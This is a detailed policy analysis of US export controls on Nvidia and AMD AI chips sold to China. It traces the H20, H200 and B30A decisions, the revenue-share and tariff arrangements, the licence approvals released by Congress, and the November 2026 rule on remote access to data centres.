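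In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips those limits covered. BIS did not name any products in that passage, but the description fits the A800 and H800, which had slower links. If slower links barely reduced a chip's value for training, a company could escape the limit by slowing the links, with little loss to its customers.

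BIS added a performance density threshold to stop buyers from replacing a few restricted chips with "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". The agency described the threshold in its press release as a way to preempt future workarounds, but Nvidia had samples of the H20 within weeks.

The rule also created a lower tier for less powerful chips that, in BIS's view, a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. BIS wanted to review sales of these chips in advance without requiring a licence for every sale, so it used a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, with a 25-day notice period. The exporter needs a written purchase order, and one notification covers all shipments under that order. BIS reviews the planned sale with the other agencies responsible for export controls.

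The exception never covers sales to military users or for military purposes. Exporters to most other countries covered by the rule can use the exception without notifying BIS.

A legal commentary on Mondaq called this tier a "grey zone" for chips that pass the density test but "contravene the original intention of the rule", and warned that such chips could later require licences. The procedure therefore gave officials some discretion to judge a chip's usefulness as well as its score. Nvidia avoided that judgement by designing the H20 to fall below the lower tier too, so it could sell the chip in China without notifying anyone.

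BIS planned to give companies 30 days before most of the rule took effect. Nvidia (2023) said in a securities filing that the products needing a licence would include the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, along with complete computers containing them. On 23 October, the government told the company that part of the rule applied at once. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), this part covered data-centre products with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, which were the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The L40, with a TPP of about 2,900, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, were not on that list. Chinese buyers lost 25 days in which they could have legally bought the strongest chips.

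Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that Nvidia expected no meaningful effect on its near-term results because worldwide demand for its products was strong. The restriction that followed in 2025 cost the company much more.

### The December 2024 memory controls

The next major rule, in December 2024, mainly targeted China's ability to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that China's leaders wanted an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry that did not rely on foreign suppliers, and that such an industry would support the country's military modernisation. BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools, and put more Chinese companies on the Entity List. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies need to make their own accelerators.

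The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that, according to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the agency's HBM limit. But memory already packaged with a processor was exempt, so a Chinese company could still buy the same kind of memory without a licence as part of an H20.

The exemption made sense as a way to hold back Chinese chip designers, because an H20 doesn't help Huawei build an Ascend processor. It fit less well with BIS's other stated reason for controlling HBM, that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth it provides. HBM inside an Nvidia product meets that need just as well. The exemption also helped Nvidia commercially. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an issue brief from a law and economics think tank, cites Gregory Allen's observation that parts of the December package benefited Nvidia by hurting its Chinese competitors.

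IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could require a licence for any data-centre chip packaged with memory that would itself need a licence if sold separately, or it could add memory bandwidth to the metrics that define a restricted chip. The first option would have been simpler because BIS could have reused its existing definitions, but IFP preferred the second because BIS could easily adjust the threshold later.

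### The April 2025 letter

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applied to sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries. On 14 April, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) made the requirement public in a securities filing the next day.

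BIS can inform a company directly that a particular sale needs a licence, in what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it. IFP had recommended such a letter for the H20 because of the separate rule on supercomputers, and Nvidia's filing gives a similar reason. The government could therefore restrict the H20 without first rewriting the general limits, which the chip still met.

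A letter is less useful to the rest of the industry. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered other chips "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The filing gave no figures and no formula for a combination. A reader could look up the H20's two bandwidths, but could not tell whether a chip with three-quarters of each would need a licence. The press later reported a memory bandwidth limit of about a third of the H20's. If that is right, the letter was much stricter than the disclosed wording suggests.

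AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) said the company had completed an initial assessment of the new controls and expected to apply for licences, but might not get them. A licence requirement is not formally a ban, although press reports often called it one. At first it had much the same effect, because it was unclear whether the government would approve any sales, as Reuters noted in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, carried by Fidelity.

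Nvidia initially expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 stock, commitments to buy parts, and related reserves. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell by almost 7% after the market closed and AMD's by 7.6%. The actual charge was $4.5 billion. In its results for the quarter ending 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the restriction and another $2.5 billion that it had been unable to ship. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. Nvidia still made a net profit of $18.8 billion in the April quarter, but the charge cut its adjusted gross margin from 71.3% to 61%.

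AMD had forecast charges of up to about $800 million and recorded roughly that amount. Its charges were smaller than Nvidia's but had a larger effect on its operating result than Nvidia's had on its own. For the second quarter of 2025, AMD (2025) reported record revenue of $7.7 billion and an operating loss of $134 million. Without the MI308 charges, it would have had an operating profit of more than $650 million.

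### Why the government moved slowly

The H20's specifications were already public in December 2023, when Gina Raimondo warned chip makers about redesigning chips around a limit, but the government did not restrict the chip for another 16 months. BIS did not have to wait for a lengthy legal procedure, because it can issue rules without proposing them first, and the letter restricting the H20 did not require a published rule.

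Limited staff may explain part of the delay. Comments on the October 2023 rule were due by 18 December 2023, but nearly a year later BIS wrote that it was still reviewing and answering them, along with comments on the April 2024 corrections. In the meantime, it had written the long December 2024 rule and had licence applications to process. The backlog is only indirect evidence of limited staff, since BIS may have put new rules ahead of answering comments.

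Consultation also took time. BIS developed the TPP formula with a technical advisory committee that gives it industry expertise, and it reviews notifications with other agencies. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule wanted more consultation, including with experts in the industries that use chips.

The need to coordinate with allies probably hindered limits on chipmaking equipment more than limits on the H20. ICLE cites Allen's account of talks with Japan and the Netherlands, in which the Dutch government disagreed with the United States about where to set the threshold for equipment. The Dutch had a commercial reason for caution, since the Dutch equipment maker ASML made 29% of its 2023 sales in China. BIS also planned to submit its 2022 chip controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on common lists of goods to control. But Nvidia is an American company,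 and the United States restricted the H20 without waiting for other countries. Negotiations with allies could still have delayed chip limits, because BIS issued its October 2023 and December 2024 chip controls together with new controls on equipment.

Companies also lobbied against the controls. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad and that foreign companies, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. According to ICLE, some politicians warned of a "death spiral" for American makers of chipmaking equipment, but analysts at SemiAnalysis found that other customers replaced the lost Chinese business within a few quarters. Officials clearly faced pressure, but it is much harder to show that this pressure delayed a particular rule.

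Officials may also have been slow to recognise why the H20 mattered. IFP argued in April 2025 that AI researchers had known for almost a year how important inference chips would be to frontier development. It wanted the White House to set up a technical team to tell policymakers about such changes. But IFP also cited reports that regulations covering the H20 might already be ready. If so, the last part of the delay came from a decision not to issue them, and more staff or better technical advice would have made little difference.

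### What buyers did with the warning

Chinese companies had good reason to expect tighter limits. In October 2023 the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) relayed press reports that BIS would update its rules at least once a year. A customer who read this would have known from the start that the H20 might not stay on sale for long.

Buyers had the clearest warning of the memory controls. According to IFP, the plans leaked almost six months before BIS issued the rule, and Huawei used the time to stockpile more than a year's supply of HBM. Exporters did not have to comply until 31 December 2024, which gave buyers another four weeks. IFP estimated that Huawei's stocks of parts, including the dies TSMC had made, might be enough for about a million Ascend 910C accelerators.

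Buyers also rushed to order the H20. By April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed orders worth more than $16 billion, enough to more than double the roughly one million H20s that IFP believed were already in China. Many observers and companies had expected the new Trump administration to restrict the chip, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules on* (2025). That expectation may have added to the orders, but it was probably not the only reason, because Chinese companies also needed more chips for inference.

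The government gave no notice this time, and most of the orders seem to have gone unfilled. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before 9 April. Even if all of those sales counted towards the $16 billion, more than two-thirds would have remained undelivered. BIS argued in its reply to comments on the 2022 rule that a long delay before a rule takes effect helps Chinese buyers stockpile, and the contrast with HBM supports this.

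### The complaint about moving limits

Nvidia objected that the government had punished it for following the rules. In its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), it said it had sold the H20 "with the approval of the previous administration" and that the chip had no market outside China. It also complained that it had no grace period to sell its inventory. The 2023 rule did not require a licence for the H20, so "approval" probably means officials knew about the sales and allowed them to continue.

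Sales that Nvidia had already made remained lawful, so the restriction was not legally retroactive. But the company had bought parts and built chips while it could still sell them freely. Fortune (2025) quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the inventory "cannot be sold or repurposed", and noted that the company did not explain in detail why it could not sell the chips to other customers. A likely reason is that Nvidia had permanently removed most of the H20's arithmetic speed, and customers elsewhere could buy an H100 or something newer.

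Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, also told investors that China's market for AI accelerators would grow to nearly $50 billion and that losing it to the restriction would benefit foreign competitors "in China and worldwide", Fortune (2025) reported. This is an objection to the limit itself, and would apply equally if BIS had given a year's notice.

The main reply is that a published limit encourages companies to design up to it. BIS cannot know in advance which features a manufacturer will reduce and which it will keep, so it has to be able to respond once it sees the product. It had told companies in the 2023 rule that it would keep reviewing the controls, including numerical parameters that "over time may need to be reevaluated". A company that builds a chip 1.3% below the limit for a single market takes the risk that the limit will move. A grace period would also have let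 Nvidia deliver many of the H20s that the government was trying to stop.

That reply is a convincing defence of changing the limit, but a less convincing defence of waiting until April 2025. Nvidia could reasonably read more than a year of uninterrupted sales as a sign that the government accepted the H20, and it committed billions of dollars on that basis. If BIS had acted in December 2023, before the delayed launch, Nvidia would probably have had much less stock to write off. Chinese companies would also have had few or none of the million H20s that IFP believed they owned when the restriction came.

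## How the rules were reversed, 2025 and 2026

The government's restriction on the H20 lasted about three months. In July 2025 officials told Nvidia that they would let it sell the chip in China again, and by January 2026 they had made it possible for the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP), to be sold there too. They also abandoned a worldwide licensing system for AI chips two days before companies had to comply with it. The government published only some of these changes as regulations.

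| Date | Change | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS sets up worldwide licensing for AI chips | Interim final rule |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing that system | Announcement |
| July 2025 | H20 sales to China may resume | Private assurance, which Nvidia made public |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay 15% of certain China revenue | Unpublished agreement, then individual licences |
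| November 2025 | The White House refuses the B30A | Statement to the press |
| December 2025 | H200 sales may go ahead for a 25% payment | Presidential post on social media |
| January 2026 | The H200 moves to case-by-case review, with a 25% import tariff | Final rule and presidential proclamation |
| May 2026 | BIS explains which older duties still apply | Guidance |
| November 2026 | BIS formally withdraws the worldwide licensing system | Interim final rule |

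### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under a presumption of denial. Every other country, including Poland and India, had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Data-centre companies that met security conditions could buy chips outside the quota, and small orders did not count towards it.

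BIS wanted to make it harder for chips to reach China through third countries, and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The quota was the closest the United States had come to limiting the total computing power a country could buy, rather than the power of each chip. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and US partners and allies. The obvious objection was that a country with a quota might buy the rest of its chips from Chinese suppliers.

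On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May, so the quotas never blocked a sale. But the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused a problem because BIS had used it to rearrange older requirements as well as to add new ones.

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send restricted chips to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the recipient was a subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia. For the most powerful chips, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into the same provision as the new worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, exporters could not tell whether it had also suspended the older requirement.

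BIS answered the question in guidance dated 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. It said that the older requirement had applied all along, and that the decision not to enforce covered only sales that did not involve such companies. It added that the guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips. An exporter that had taken the May 2025 announcement to cover other sales too may have broken the law without knowing it.

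The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including its control on the weights of advanced models, in the same regulation that restricted remote access to chips abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one of the rule's licence exceptions, Advanced Compute Manufacturing. The regulation is another interim final rule, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027. Unusually for an agency announcing its own rule, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

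### The H20 returns at a price

Nvidia announced in mid-July 2025 that it was applying for licences to sell the H20 in China and that the US government had assured it of approval. The government's April letter stayed in force. Because the letter only required a licence, officials did not have to repeal anything when they changed their minds about granting one.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the H20 was several steps behind Nvidia's best product, and President Trump later called it "obsolete". The chip's age was a weak reason for the change, since the H20 had been almost as old in April, when the government cited the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

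BIS began granting licences in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned that such a request could expose it to lawsuits and put it at a disadvantage against competitors that did not have to pay.

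A payment does not make a chip less useful in a supercomputer. Officials could have believed without contradiction that the risk was small and that the public should share in the profit, but then they had little reason to impose the restriction. They may instead have valued the H20 restriction partly as something to trade with China for magnets and with Nvidia for revenue.

### From the B30A to the H200

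By August 2025 Nvidia was preparing another chip for China, the B30A. It belonged to the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the Hopper generation of the H100, H200 and H20. According to press reports, it would have one of the two processor dies in Nvidia's B300 and half its speed. The B300 performs about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, so the B30A's TPP would be about 7,500 × 4 = 30,000, almost 13 times the H20's and nearly twice the H200's.

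Nvidia designed earlier products such as the H20 to fall just below a published limit. The B30A was half of a B300, but its performance would still have been more than six times the limit of 4,800, so it would have needed a licence. Nvidia cut it down because it needed an exception, and half of a B300 was easier to defend politically than a whole one. Trump encouraged this approach in August when he said he might accept a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance.

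In early November, after Trump had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, the White House said it was not interested in selling China Nvidia's most advanced chips at that time. Press reports said it had told federal agencies that it would not permit sales of the B30A. As with the H20's return, the White House published no threshold that companies could use to determine which Blackwell chip, if any, might be acceptable.

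On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. He said the same approach would apply to AMD and other American companies, and that the deal excluded Blackwell chips and their successors. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months before the government eased its policy. BIS turned the announcement into a rule in 38 days, compared with the almost 18 months it had taken to respond to the H20.

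### What an exporter must show

Under its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews export applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also certify that the sale meets further conditions. An application without these certifications, or a commitment to provide them before export, remains subject to the presumption of denial.

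The exporter must first show that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer, allowing for normal lead times. This covers orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia cannot ship H200s to Shanghai if doing so would delay Blackwell chips for Texas. In late 2025, members of Congress had proposed a similar priority for American buyers in a bill called the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove it from the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

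The exporter must also certify that chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users. TSMC makes both Hopper and Blackwell chips on closely related 4-nanometre processes, so it could use much of the same capacity for either. On a strict reading, an exporter could meet this condition only if the chips were already in stock or US demand was fully satisfied. BIS did not say how it would judge what a factory would otherwise have made.

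The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer will screen its own customers. It must also list any planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not, without BIS's agreement, pass on model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application. Much of this information comes from the Chinese customer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but checking who is using a server in Shenzhen would be much harder than checking how many chips Nvidia has sold in California.

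The independent laboratory must test each shipment in the United States and choose its own sample. It cannot have a financial interest in the buyer or seller, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time, for any reason. If that happens, an exporter that used the laboratory loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent directly from other countries and for chips going to Chinese companies' facilities outside China. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Singapore. The requirement to ship from the United States also has a financial purpose, since nearly all the chips come from Taiwan and must pass through US customs on the way.

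### What the 50% cap counts

BIS applies the 50% cap to total TPP in the binding text of the rule, but to shipments in the explanation before it. Both totals are for the same chip, and the American total runs from the chip's commercial launch to the application date.

The two versions set the same limit for a single product, because every unit has the same TPP. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China under either version.

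The starting date makes more difference. The cap is based on every chip sold in the United States since the product first went on sale, including those no longer in use. A product that has sold well for two years therefore starts with a large allowance, which can grow but never shrink. BIS also gave each eligible product its own allowance and set no limit on the total. The cap limits China to half as many H200s as American customers have bought, but a planner cannot use it to work out how much computing power China will have in any given year.

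### Limits drawn around products already on sale

BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of eligible chips. Their TPPs are about 15,832 and 20,900, which puts the MI325X less than half a percent below the limit. Its memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second is also within the limit. Chip makers had left margins of one or two percent when they designed products to fit the earlier limits. This time BIS designed the limit to fit AMD's chip, and the margin was even smaller.

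Trump's import tariff proclamation of 14 January 2026 covers chips in two narrow TPP ranges, 14,000 to 17,500 and 20,800 to 21,100, each paired with a range of memory bandwidth. The H200 falls in the first and the MI325X in the second. The ranges were evidently drawn to fit particular chips rather than based on how much computing power threatens national security.

However, BIS closed off the method Nvidia had used since 2022, which was to design new chips that fell just below the limits. The rule's summary restricts the new policy to chips "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication". A new chip designed to score 20,999 would not qualify, because American customers could not already buy it on 15 January 2026.

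The binding provisions do not repeat that requirement, but the volume cap has much the same effect. It limits exports to half of a chip's American sales, so a chip with no American sales has no allowance. For this purpose, BIS identifies a chip by its TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption. A slower version of an existing chip would therefore probably count as a new product, and the original's sales would not count toward its allowance. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since launch. The cap would exclude a chip like the H20, which Nvidia said had no market outside China.

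A company could try to get around the cap by launching a new chip in the United States first and applying later. The summary rules this out, but the binding text arguably does not. Even so, the company would have to sell two of the chips to American customers for each one it sent to China, and those customers would have little reason to buy a chip whose performance was limited to meet an export rule. The cap works because it depends on demand in an open market, which a designer cannot change by disabling part of a chip.

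### Can the government charge for an export?

The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it refused to allow even a tax that did not single out exports to fall on goods on their way abroad. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a charge of 0.125% on the value of exported cargo, which Congress had imposed to pay for harbour upkeep. The government may charge exporters for services if the fee fairly matches those services, but the Court found that a charge based on the cargo's value did not meet this requirement.

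The 15% share of H20 revenue looks much like the harbour charge, because it was a percentage of the sale value and the government provided no service apart from the licence. One possible defence is that Nvidia agreed to pay, so nobody "laid" a tax. This is not very persuasive, since Nvidia could not sell the chips without the government's permission, and the ban on export taxes would mean little if officials could avoid it by asking exporters to volunteer.

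The better defence is that the Constitution protects goods exported from a state, and a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China never enters a US state. US export controls cover such a chip because it is made with American technology, but that does not necessarily make it an export from California.

That defence does not help with the Export Control Reform Act, which prohibits fees in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Officials could reply that the payment depended on sales, so a company that received a licence but sold nothing would owe nothing. But they granted the licences only after the companies had agreed to pay, and the prohibition covers any fee "in connection with" an application. This is probably the stronger legal objection to the H20 arrangement.

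The government collects its 25% on the H200 as an import tariff, which the president imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section allows restrictions on imports that threaten national security. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect the tariff. An import duty is not a licence fee, and the Constitution does not forbid it. Laboratory testing gives the government another reason to bring the chips into the country.

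A court could still consider the tariff's effect. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, so the duty falls mainly on chips imported for re-export. US customs law often refunds duties on goods that importers later export, and the government can keep this money only by withholding the refund. Routing H200s through the United States for testing also makes the case for constitutional protection stronger than it was for the H20, because the H200s then leave from a US state.

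Although the companies that pay are in the best position to sue the government, they have the least interest in doing so. If Nvidia won, it would save 25% but would still need licences from the government.

### Selling to keep China dependent

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI policy, argued that the United States wins if the world builds AI on American technology. Chinese developers write much of their software for Nvidia's chips, and switching suppliers is slow and expensive. If American companies leave, those developers have to learn to use Huawei's chips, and Huawei can use the revenue from a large home market to develop better products and sell them abroad. Nvidia makes the same argument, and in April 2026 Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reported.

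The second part of the case is that sales in China help to pay for the next generation of American chips, because Nvidia spends part of its revenue on research. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) made a similar plea on behalf of the industry, urging Congress to keep chip limits out of the defence bill.

Critics reply that computing power is the United States' main advantage over China in AI, and that selling the H200 gives some of it away. IFP opposed the sale of both Blackwell and Hopper chips. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Huawei cannot make enough good chips to meet Chinese demand, with or without competition from Nvidia. If he is right, Chinese companies will buy H200s in addition to the same number of Huawei's Ascend processors, which will increase China's total computing power.

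The two sides disagree mainly about whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Sacks's argument depends on American chips replacing Huawei's sales, now or in the near future. McGuire's account is more plausible while Chinese developers are short of chips, because Huawei can sell everything it makes. Sacks's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories could meet most of the demand.

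The reversals also weaken the dependence argument, because a customer becomes dependent on a supplier it expects to keep. By the end of 2025, the US government had cut off Chinese buyers from the A100, the A800 and H800, and the H20, the last without notice. A Chinese company could use the H200 while it was available and still prepare its software for Huawei's chips. Beijing was also limiting purchases of American chips.

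How much sales to China help fund Nvidia's research depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. A sale brings in new money if American customers would not have bought the same chips, but adds little revenue otherwise. The January rule, at least on paper, permits only sales that bring in new money, so its supply conditions support the revenue argument but also limit the possible revenue. Nvidia was already making far more profit than it would need to finance a new chip.

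Opposition came from both parties. Republicans Moolenaar and Banks and Democrats Warren and Kim had all pressed the administration for tighter controls. When Xi met Trump in September 2026, Warren, Kim and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference about it (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Two months later, Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

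### Licences under the January rule

The public learned how many licences BIS had granted only because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records on 19 November 2026. The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps applications confidential, but Mast used a power in the same law to publish them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

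The approvals came to about 26% of the chips requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that they included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If the 50% cap applied to all the approved chips, Nvidia and AMD must have sold at least 1.76 million chips of the same models in the United States. If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be 13.9 billion, nearly six times that of the million H20s that IFP believed China had in April 2025. The true figure depends on how many were other models and how many arrived.

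EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) dates the licences from December 2025 to May 2026, so some may have been granted before the January rule, under the presumption of denial. It also reports that BIS had marked them "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of chips had reached China and Hong Kong.

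The committee objected that some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, were on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr reports that the department added some of them only after BIS had approved their licences. The approvals show that the two departments viewed the same companies differently, but they do not prove that BIS broke its own conditions, because the January rule excludes "military end users", a category that the export regulations define separately. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

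The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November 2026, raised doubts about how carefully BIS had reviewed the applications. Three anonymous people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. A manager may have good reasons to clear a backlog, but the strictness of case-by-case review depends on the people who carry it out, and the conditions on customers and factory capacity require more judgement than a TPP limit does. Warren had already invoked a statutory power in July to demand enforcement records, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

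On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She said it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending 25 October and that its forecast included none. At 25%, the government's share of those sales would be at most about $600 million, and less if customs officials valued the chips below their final price. Reuters reported that Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

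The timing suggests several possible reasons. BIS had released its remote access rule two days earlier. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned on 12 November over a relationship with an executive whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The Justice and Commerce departments were also investigating whether Nvidia's customers had illegally sent chips on to China. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump vouched for him, which added to demands in Congress for stricter limits.

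Congress may take some of these decisions away from BIS. In July, Senator Banks secured a place for his AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it and two other chip bills in the final package. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

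The AI OVERWATCH Act would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The refusal to allow B30A sales so far rests on a White House statement, and the Act would put it into law. The Act would not prohibit sales of the H200. In early December 2026 companies could still apply to sell that chip under the January rule, although Nvidia had told investors not to expect any revenue from China.

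## Rented chips and chips sent through third countries

US limits on individual chips restrict which chips a Chinese company can receive, but until November 2026 they did little to restrict which chips it could use over a network. A developer in Beijing that could buy nothing better than an H20 could rent H100s or newer chips in a Malaysian data centre. Other restricted chips reached China through diversion, in which buyers in third countries send chips on in breach of the licence rules. Users of either route got full-strength chips, so it hardly mattered to them where BIS had set its limits or how closely Nvidia had designed its chips to fit them.

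### Why renting was lawful

Remote access means using chips in a data centre over a network without owning or receiving them. The customer uploads data and a program, the chips run the program, and the customer downloads the results. Distance is a small obstacle even for training. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, at roughly four bytes each, come to about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 13 hours. The finished model's 671 billion weights, at one byte each, would take under ten minutes to download.

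US export rules cover sending goods, software and technology abroad. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to those rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips themselves were still exports, but whether the seller needed a licence depended on where the data centre operator was located and who owned it. A Singaporean operator with no Chinese parent could therefore buy H100s without a licence and rent them to a Chinese company that could not buy them itself.

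Operators had good grounds for renting chips to Chinese customers, but they could not be certain that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would agree. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence for chips destined for a company with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. If an operator filled a building with chips for a single Chinese tenant, an official could argue that the chips had been destined for that tenant all along and so had needed a licence. In its November 2026 rule, BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave companies headquartered in China remote access. In Wiley's view, the controls had not barred this access.

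The Bureau of Industry and Security had already begun to ask about remote users in January 2026, but only in licence applications under its new policy for chips bound for China.

### The licence requirement for data centres

BIS released its remote access rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. It controls where the chips go and does not redefine remote access as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement covers chips in entry 3A090 and computers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

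US export rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask who the tenants are. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate whether persons in the embargoed countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

The export control still applies to the chips after they are sold. If a data centre opens with only European customers and later gives Chinese companies more access than the rule permits, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Server manufacturers also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. US rules often exempt foreign goods with a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does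 not apply here.

Operators that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this threat because exporters had already shipped the operators' chips before the rule existed. An operator that ignored the deadline could keep running its present chips but might be unable to buy more, which would be a serious penalty because the business depends on new hardware.

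BIS will review applications case by case, but its January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies' own facilities outside China. A Chinese developer may therefore now have a better chance of renting chips in Singapore than of building its own facility there. The difference makes some sense, because a foreign operator can cut off a tenant, and US officials can pressure the operator.

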